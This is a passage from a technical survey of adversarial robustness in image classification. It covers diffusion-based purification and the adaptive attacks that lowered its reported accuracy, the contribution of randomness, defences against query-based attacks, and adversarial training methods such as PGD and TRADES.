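‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂.

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The bound is lowest at t* = 0, when there is no purification. This is a reason to keep t* small, but it does not show that purification brings an image closer to the original. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the middle term alone is more than seven times the length of the largest perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that in practice purifiers rarely restore the original, and mostly suppress perturbations or redirect them in a consistent direction.

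### The first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging over 20 draws of the noise. They ran AutoAttack's standard and random modes on 512 images and reported the lower accuracy. The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained networks in their paper that used no extra data. Accuracies are in percent, and budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and network | Budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
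|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 87.50 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | 90.07 | 71.29 | 88.74 | 66.60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 64.02 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 73.63 | 43.18 | 66.50 | 35.50 |

DiffPure's advantage seemed even larger against attacks that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, but only 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks of length 1 and 4.8% under attacks that distort the image's geometry. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three types of attack.

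Nie and colleagues also ran the query-based Square Attack by itself. The defended classifier kept 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they took as direct evidence against gradient masking. This evidence was weak because noise also disrupts query-based attacks.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the classifier and all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every step, which takes too much memory when each step is a pass through a large network.

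Many early evaluations used BPDA to avoid the problem, computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which change an image little. But diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximation gives inaccurate gradients.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation, without storing intermediate values. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They compared the computed gradients with known ones in a one-dimensional Gaussian example, which is much simpler than an image network.

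Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, took a simpler approach, replacing the long denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and backpropagating through it directly. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct backpropagation.

Besides the bad gradients, the choice of attack was a problem. In the same study, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD, probably in part because AutoAttack stops once the classifier makes a single error.

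Accuracy that stops falling as draws are added can also be misleading, because averaging gradients removes only random error. If every gradient is wrong in the same way, extra draws cannot help, and accuracy levels off early even though the attack is still weak. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy stopped falling at about five draws per step, so 20 seemed more than enough, but this result does not rule out an error shared by all the gradients.

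*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) backpropagates through the purification process one segment at a time, so memory use barely grows with the number of steps. It also keeps attacking images that the network has already misclassified, and adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps. *ADBM* (2024) reports a further adaptive attack. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

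| Test | Attack | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60 | 66.06 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened process | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| *ADBM* | Its own adaptive attack | Not given | 45.83 |

These attacks give similar results, and that agreement is more convincing than any one figure. The DiffAttack results are all multiples of 1/128, so the test sets were probably small. With 128 images, a result of 47% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Under these attacks, DiffPure is almost 20 percentage points behind the adversarially trained networks it had appeared to beat.

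Re-tests on ImageNet gave different results for ResNet-50. Accuracy was 38.71% under Lee and Kim's attack, about level with the best adversarially trained network, but 28.13% under DiffAttack. Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, which may explain the gap.

### Scoring a purifier whose answers vary

All the figures in the table measure how often the purifier is right on a single pass. A figure of 50% could mean that the purifier is always right on half the adversarial images and always wrong on the other half, or that it has an even chance on every image, and one pass per image is not enough to distinguish the two cases. If an attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one error, accuracy stays at 50% in the first case but drops to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, in the second.

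Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that single-pass tests understate the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. They also criticise EOT, which averages gradients over random draws of the noise, because different draws can call for different perturbations and the average gradient may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit, and they test each image over several passes.

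Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the idea behind purification. The purifier is a neural network, and they argue that the attacker's gradient mainly steers the diffusion model into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute purification's earlier strong results to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once, and report that robustness falls sharply when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

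Whether resubmission should count depends on the threat model. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can usually try again, but other attackers may have only one chance. Clean images also need to be tested over repeated passes, because a purifier with 89% clean accuracy per pass will mislabel some of them given enough passes. Without that baseline, a low score over ten passes could reflect an unreliable purifier more than a good attack.

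A defender can make the answers more consistent by combining many passes. Lee and Kim found that, on CIFAR-10 with twice the usual noise (t* = 0.2), combining 40 passes raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. A fair test of this defence should attack the combined answer and report how often that answer changes when the same image is submitted again.

### Newer purifiers

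Some methods guide the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) says current research focuses on such guidance but lacks basic evaluation. Lee and Kim's tests of one such method, GDMP, suggest why such evaluation matters. On CIFAR-10, guidance based on structural similarity raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75%. Robust accuracy barely changed under BPDA, from 75.23% to 74.02%, but fell from 38.44% to 6.88% under PGD with better gradients. This is probably because keeping the result close to the input also preserves the perturbation the input contains.

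Lee and Kim's own purifier runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, adding less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 55.82% robust accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure but behind adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison reached 39.11%. However, they could attack it only through shortened versions of the process, so these figures may be too high for much the same reason as DiffPure's were.

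Nie and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did better than either defence alone, but the result reversed when the attack used Lee and Kim's gradients. Purification at t* = 0.1 then lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and doubling t* lowered it to 52.97%. A weaker network lost only 1.3 points at t* = 0.1, which is close to the spread between runs. ME-Net and the random transformations of Sitawarin and colleagues had also made adversarial training worse.

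The highest recent claims come from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), whose purifier adjusts the image repeatedly instead of running the diffusion model backwards once. At each iteration, the diffusion model cleans the image at a high noise level, which removes more of the perturbation, and at a low one, which keeps more detail. The purifier then moves the image towards a combination of the two results. *TARO* reports 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the attack approximated the gradient of the whole process with a single step.

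The same purifier's accuracy was only 69.21% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, which casts doubt on its ℓ∞ accuracy, reported as 19 points higher. Spread over 3,072 values, an ℓ2 change of that length averages about 2.3 levels per value, so many of those attacks should fit inside the 8-level ℓ∞ budget with little trimming. This suggests that the ℓ∞ attack missed many adversarial examples.

When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, accuracy was 71.09%. Even this figure may be too high, because AutoAttack again seems to be a weaker test than PGD. An earlier purifier in their comparison scored 64.96% under PGD and 74.22% under AutoAttack.

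A version of TARO that also models the attacker's perturbations kept 87.50% accuracy in the full AutoAttack test. It needs adversarial examples for training, so it loses some of purification's independence from particular attacks. It also kept 90.10% under a low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* that reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. That attack limits how different the image looks, not its ℓ∞ distance, so the 0.0% does not replace the 46% in the earlier tests. The 90.10% does not establish robustness in general either, because the attack targets standard diffusion purifiers and TARO works differently.

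For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best-supported accuracy figure is still DiffPure's 45% to 47% on a single pass. Claims above 70% for newer purifiers rest on their designers' own tests, and accuracy under repeated submission could be much lower.

### Time per image

On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, DiffPure at t* = 0.1 took 10.56 seconds to process one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 took 17.14 seconds, 276 times as long as the classifier alone. The time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues concede that the delay rules out real-time use. Faster samplers would help, but the more robust designs need more computation. Lee and Kim's purifier takes 470 denoising steps per run on CIFAR-10 and combines ten runs, so at DiffPure's speed per step it would need over eight minutes to label one image.

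## What the randomness itself contributes

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and DiffPure removes the noise it has added. Either step might protect a classifier even if the attacker knew every random number in advance, so it is hard to tell whether unpredictability helps by itself. One argument that it does comes from game theory, where a player whose opponent moves second can often do better by randomising between strategies.

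### Randomised mixtures as a game

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) models attack and defence in binary classification as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier, then the attacker sees it and moves each input by up to ε to cause as many errors as possible. The attacker also incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input moved, which represents limited resources or the risk of detection.

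Suppose the defender uses a single classifier h₁. The attacker moves only the inputs within ε of h₁'s boundary, since moving any others would incur the penalty λ and achieve nothing. After the attack, the inputs in the strip along each side of the boundary come mostly from the opposite class, so the defender's best reply is a classifier h₂ that swaps the labels there. But h₂ has a different boundary, so the attacker needs a different attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that these replies never reach a stable pair, because no single classifier and single attack are best replies to each other.

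They then prove that the defender can improve on h₁ by using it with probability α and h₂ otherwise, provided α is above both λ and 1 − λ. For example, if λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, an attacker facing h₁ alone gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by pushing a correctly classified input over the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move works only when the defender draws h₁, so the attacker gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The mixture also lets the attacker push inputs from further out into the strip where h₂ is wrong, but that works only 10% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.2, so the attacker leaves those inputs alone.

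The theorem therefore depends on the price. In the usual threat model the attacker can alter every image for free, and with λ = 0 the condition would require α to be above 1. Without a price, this mixture beats h₁ only if the strip contains more correctly classified inputs than the band just outside it. In an illustration by Pinot and colleagues, eight attacks succeed against the best ordinary classifier, seven after adversarial training and 6.5 on average against an even mixture, but a different arrangement of points could reverse that order. (They also assume that the attacker does not randomise. This is harmless, because an attacker who already knows the mixture gains nothing by choosing attacks at random.)

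If there are two classes and the attacker incurs no penalty for perturbing inputs, then for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) examines when this holds. To see why it can, let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier labels x as +1, and build a deterministic classifier that returns +1 whenever p(x) is above some threshold t. Suppose x belongs to class +1 and the attacker can push p down to 0.7 but no further. The randomised classifier then errs with probability 0.3. The deterministic one errs only if t is at least 0.7, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for class −1. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same error under attack as the randomised one, so at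 least one of them does no worse.

For a mixture of two networks, these deterministic classifiers are easy to build. The first is the network with the larger weight, the second returns +1 if either network does, and the third returns +1 only if both do.

This argument fails if the attacker is penalised for changing the image, because the full penalty λ applies even though the change works only part of the time. It can also fail when there are more than two classes. For example, three images from three different classes could be placed so that the attacker can turn any two of them into the same image, but never all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared image one label, so at most one of the three classes is safe and accuracy under attack is at most 1/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time, whichever image the attacker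 starts from. Randomness could therefore help on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, though nobody has shown that its images are arranged like this.

On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network the other 20%. They trained the second network in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first. They report that the mixture was 55% accurate under 100-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83%. Because they knew the mixing probabilities, they could average over the two networks exactly instead of sampling.

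The 55% is almost certainly too high. An attacker could attack only the first network, which should then be right on about 42% of images if it is as robust as the baseline. Even if the second network never made a mistake, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. For ℓ2 attacks of length 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but the reported figure is 53%. The attacks used on the mixture seem to have been weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

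In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) reached a similar conclusion using ARC, an attack they designed for such mixtures. ARC compromised this defence, and they found that tests with earlier adaptive attacks had overestimated the robustness of randomised ensembles. The earlier attacks probably fell short partly because an ordinarily trained network reacts strongly to small changes, so it can dominate the averaged gradient even though fooling it contributes only 20% to the attack's success rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag still think randomised ensembles deserve more work, partly because of their hardware efficiency, and call for versions with provable robustness.

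A single noisy pass does come with a proof of a kind. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, study a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input once and returns whatever label results. They show that an attack of ℓ2 length r can raise its expected error by at most

2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

which is the most by which the probability of any outcome can differ between two noise clouds whose centres are r apart. With r = σ = 0.5, the bound is 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they report a clean accuracy of over 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against attacks of length 0.5.

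This guarantee needs unpredictable noise, since an attacker who knew the noise could attack the network at the shifted image. But by the same threshold argument, with two classes, a deterministic classifier that puts some threshold on the same noise probabilities does at least as well. A threshold of one half gives the majority vote of randomised smoothing.

### Fixing the noise in advance

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the defender resets the seed to the same value before every prediction, every image gets the same noise, and the defence becomes deterministic without any other change. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three CIFAR-10 defences deterministic in this way and attacked the random and deterministic versions of each with PGD.

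Randomised smoothing was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used at least 100 copies for their predictions. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining predictions around the image. An energy-based purifier was also almost equally robust with fixed and fresh noise at all four perturbation sizes they examined.

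DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 67% with one noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. However, Nie and colleagues had measured clean accuracies of 89% to 90%, so this attack barely lowered accuracy when the noise was fresh. Stronger attacks reduced it to between 45% and 47%. The 21-point difference between one pattern and fresh noise is therefore probably due more to this attack than to the defence.

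The result with three patterns supports this reading. An attacker who knows all three can compute a gradient for each at every step and follow the average, without having to predict the noise. It may still be harder to find an image that fools the network under three patterns than under one.

Fixed noise voids the certificate of randomised smoothing if the attacker knows the seed. The certificate relies on the noisy copies being a fair sample, and the attacker can search for an image where they are not. Lucas and colleagues were surprised that knowing the noise did not help PGD in practice, and did not establish why.

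A large enough set of fixed draws would be safe even from an attacker who knows them, as Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove. Take an image on which a randomised classifier errs at most 40% of the time, whatever the attacker does. For any one attacked version of the image, the chance that most of t fixed draws give the wrong label shrinks exponentially as t grows. The attacker can choose among |A| versions, so the defender needs enough draws to cover all of them at once. Their theorem uses

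t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

draws, where η is the margin below one half (0.1 in this example) and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so |A| is at most 17³⁰⁷² and its logarithm is at most about 8,700. With δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 87 million draws. Its factor of 100 is larger than necessary, but a standard bound on random sums (Hoeffding's inequality) still gives about 435,000. In principle, then, a defender can do without unpredictability, but only by using a very large number of draws. The theorem does not explain why five fixed copies were enough against PGD, and an attack designed to exploit the known noise might do better.

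Ahmadi and colleagues also tested fixed randomness on a defence by Dong and Xu (2023), which fills three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random numbers. A vote over 11 networks with fixed filters kept 63.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws, and clean accuracies were 86.0% and 85.8%. The comparison is uneven because the 11 networks were trained separately, and ensembles of separately trained networks can be more accurate anyway. Both versions were also more accurate under AutoAttack (67.0% and 65.9%) than under PGD, which again suggests that the attacks were too weak to measure the robustness of either.

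### Submitting the same image again

Resubmitting an image can wear down any classifier that draws fresh noise, not only a diffusion purifier. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability p each time, it gets N submissions in a row right with probability

p^N.

If a network with injected noise classifies an image correctly with probability 0.99 on each independent try, the probability that it is correct on every try falls to 0.90 after 10 tries and 0.37 after 100. The attacker does not have to change the image between tries or know anything about the network.

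Suppose that p is 0.99 for every image. A version with fixed noise would label about 99% of images correctly, however often someone submitted them. With fresh noise on each try, only about 37% of images would be labelled correctly on all of 100 tries. Lucas and colleagues state this advantage of fixed noise for each image separately, but it holds only on average. The fixed noise would mislabel about 1% of images every time, while fresh noise would usually label those images correctly.

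To measure the effect, they ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, with no adversarial perturbation, through a smoothed network's base classifier. They split the copies into groups and took a vote within each, treating each group as one submission. Under repeated submission, fresh noise did worse than fixed noise at every group size they tried, including 100.

Voting protects an image much better when the correct label has a clear majority under noise. With two classes and 100 noisy copies per vote, a correct label with a 70% share loses only about one 100-copy vote in 65,000. With a 60% share, it loses about 2% of these votes, so it has only an 11% chance of winning every vote if the image is submitted 100 times. An attacker who can also perturb the image would aim for such narrow majorities. The abstention rule of Cohen and colleagues turns most of these errors into abstentions,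 which may or may not be acceptable, depending on the application.

A service can reduce this risk by limiting how often a user submits the same image. With fixed noise, an attacker who finds one adversarial image can keep using it on every copy of the model.

### Attackers who can only query

Randomness has a better case against attackers who see only the model's outputs, because it disrupts the measurements they rely on. Many such attacks estimate the gradient by finite differences. Let f(x) be the lead of the top class over the runner-up, which the attacker wants to reduce. The attacker picks m random directions uᵢ, moves a small distance μ along each, and calculates

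(1/m) Σᵢ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ.

Directions that change f a lot count for more in the sum, so it points roughly along the gradient.

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and three co-authors published in 2021, adds Gaussian noise to the input on every query. Each difference then compares two images with different noise. For small changes, the probe alters f by a random amount with standard deviation μ‖∇f‖, and the two draws of noise alter it by √2 · σ‖∇f‖. The gradient's length ‖∇f‖ appears in both, so only the ratio σ/μ matters. To estimate the gradient as accurately as before, the attacker needs about

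1 + 2(σ/μ)²

times as many probes. That is three times as many if the probe is as large as the noise, and about 200 times as many if it is a tenth as large.

The attacker can respond with larger probes. If the probes are ten times the size of the noise, the overhead is only 2%. But a large probe measures the average slope over a wide region, which may differ from the slope at the image. The attacker can also repeat each query k times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by k but uses k times as many queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries, repeating each one ten times leaves enough for only 100 different images. The defender cannot raise σ freely, because more noise lowers clean accuracy.

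Much the same applies to noise in the hidden features, as in the randomised feature defence of Nguyen and co-authors, but the effect also depends on how sensitive f is to the features compared with the pixels, which varies between layers and images. Noise on the output hinders the attacker in a similar way, because the attacker divides the random difference between two outputs by μ.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several such defences. They list the randomised feature defence among their baselines but give no results for it. The table shows each attack's success rate, in percent, against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2. The input noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0–1 colour scale.

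| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Output noise | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, ℓ2 | 82.7 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 28.1 |
| SignAttack, ℓ∞ | 99.0 | 66.5 | 38.8 | 14.5 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 30.7 |
| BruSLeAttack, few pixels | 79.8 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 38.6 |

Input noise worked best against Bandit, which estimates gradients, and worst against attacks that make large changes. Square Attack alters a whole square of pixels at a time, and BruSLeAttack completely replaces individual pixels. Both therefore change the output by a large amount compared with the noise, which fits the ratio σ/μ. BruSLeAttack did slightly better against input noise than against no defence, perhaps because each query gives the network another chance to make a mistake.

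Gradient confusion, the strongest defence in the table, uses no randomness. It alters the class probabilities the model returns so that they imply a misleading gradient. For each query, it calculates how the true class scores depend on the input, then searches for altered probabilities whose implied gradient points as far from the true one as possible, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change to 0.5. Repeating a query returns the same misleading answer, so averaging does not help the attacker. The defence adds about 15% to inference time.

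The paper's explanation of why this works is incomplete. During Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the implied gradient was on average only 25° to 28° away from the true one, and a step 28° away from the true gradient still makes 88% of the possible progress. Square Attack keeps or rejects each step based only on the sign of the change in f, and Javeri and colleagues' theorem implies that an angle of 28° makes at least 16% of these decisions wrong when the steps are very small. That should slow the attack, but it does not obviously explain a drop in success from 99% to 31%. The ℓ∞ attacks that succeeded needed only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence, so the search seems either to succeed almost at once or to get stuck.

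An attacker can also avoid the altered probabilities by using only the top label, which gradient confusion never changes. Such an attack works as it would against the undefended network. Javeri and colleagues tested only attacks that use the scores, which usually need fewer queries than label-only attacks. They included two adaptive versions of Square Attack, which succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images against a vision transformer for ImageNet. One of them averages ten answers per query, which does not help against a deterministic defence. The plain ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 33.8%, so the adaptive versions were weaker than it if they used the same norm, which the paper does not specify.

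Transferred adversarial examples are built on another network, so noise can help only by changing the label of the finished image. In *Noisy Computations during Inference*, Qin and Vucinic (2018) tested whether the noise that analogue chips add to every calculation protects adversarially trained networks from these examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66.52% without noise to 67.65% when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each signal. At 30% the gain had almost disappeared, and at 40% accuracy fell to 63.39%. On MNIST, the best noise level raised accuracy from 97.40% to 97.90%. Qin and Vucinic chose the best noise levels using the same images on which they report the gains, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

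## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

Adversarial training puts the whole defence into the network's weights, which leaves an attacker no noise to average out.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

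min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. One update on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
2. Take k steps of PGD with the weights held fixed. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to obtain the input gradient.
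3. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the loss against the true labels.
4. Backpropagate this loss and update the weights, as in ordinary training.

The attacked images are then useless, because the network has changed. The next time the same photograph comes up, PGD starts again.

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass. With k = 7 attack steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, an adversarial training update takes eight of each, and with the now common k = 10 it takes eleven. An attack step can use slightly less compute than a training step because it needs no gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for an update with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

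Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the loss were smooth and the attack found its exact maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss would then equal the gradient of the loss at the maximising perturbation. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

More seriously, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss much more damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The team conjectures that an attacker who relies on gradients cannot do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks.

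The method also needs large networks, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box of perturbed images around each photograph. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. Their CIFAR-10 model, a residual network ten times the usual width, reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

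### TRADES and the weight on robustness

This objective trains only on attacked images, so the defender has no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

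min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term penalises errors on the clean image, and the second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked images, whether or not those outputs are correct. The attack used in training therefore searches for the x′ whose output differs most from f(x), without using the true label. It starts from x plus a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, because at x itself the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero.

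The weight 1/λ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracies are in percent.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy worsens steadily as the weight increases. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses, but between 1 and 5 it gains only about one.

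With a weight of 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% under the same attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also tried a regulariser from 2016 that creates x′ by adding Gaussian noise to the image instead of attacking it. That network had a clean accuracy of 94.6% and a robust accuracy of 0.15%. A different noise level might have done slightly better, but the gap is so large that the gain must come mainly from training on the worst perturbations the search finds rather than on random ones.

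### Single-step training and its collapse

The attack steps take most of the computation, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take only one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack if the loss is linear over the allowed perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues found that training against FGSM works reasonably well for small perturbation budgets, but for large ones the network showed no resistance to PGD. FGSM training measures the loss only at the single point where the step lands, so the network can reduce the loss there and leave it high elsewhere, which is a form of gradient masking produced by the training itself.

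Two later methods made adversarial training workable with less computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) takes the input gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and reuses each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020) returns to FGSM but starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. On RobustBench, their networks keep 41.5% and 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The 43.2% result is more impressive because it comes from a much smaller network.

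The random start makes the failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Training may go well for many epochs before accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. This is called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset. A single-step method called N-FGSM stayed within about one point of 10-step training at the three smaller of four budgets (22.7% against 23.8% at the smallest). At the largest budget, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, compared with 4.1% for 10-step training. Adding a regulariser designed to prevent the collapse raised N-FGSM's accuracy to 3.5%.

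Single-step training is reasonable when computing power is limited and the allowed perturbation is small, provided the developer tests the network against PGD throughout training. Developers still use ten PGD steps to train the most robust networks.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

Multi-step training has its own overfitting problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. Robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, then declines for the rest of training.

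The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) did this and reached 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES at 53.1%. Their network is twice as wide as the TRADES one, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that early stopping can account for much of TRADES's improvement over the original method.

Overfitting also suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) provides the clearest evidence, comparing the same 70-layer architecture trained with and without extra photographs. They raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. The extra photographs do not need human labels, because the second term of TRADES does not use the label.

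Where extra photographs are not available, a diffusion model trained on the existing training set can generate millions of new images. In 2021, a network trained with 100 million generated images slightly outperformed the one trained with extra photographs. In 2023, a better diffusion model and 50 million images added more than four points.

Training on generated images works even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, probably because the classifier no longer sees the same few images often enough to memorise them. This use of a diffusion model also avoids the difficulties of purification. The diffusion model is needed only before the classifier goes into use, so it does not slow down predictions or complicate the attacker's gradients.

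The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using RobustBench's best known robust accuracy for each network. WRN-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Accuracies are in percent.

| Year and main change | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.1 | 44.0 |
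| 2019, TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| 2019, unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | Photographs | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020, larger network | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2020, larger network and more data | WRN-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021, generated images | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023, better diffusion model | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 |
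| 2024, scaling laws | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |

### How far scaling can go

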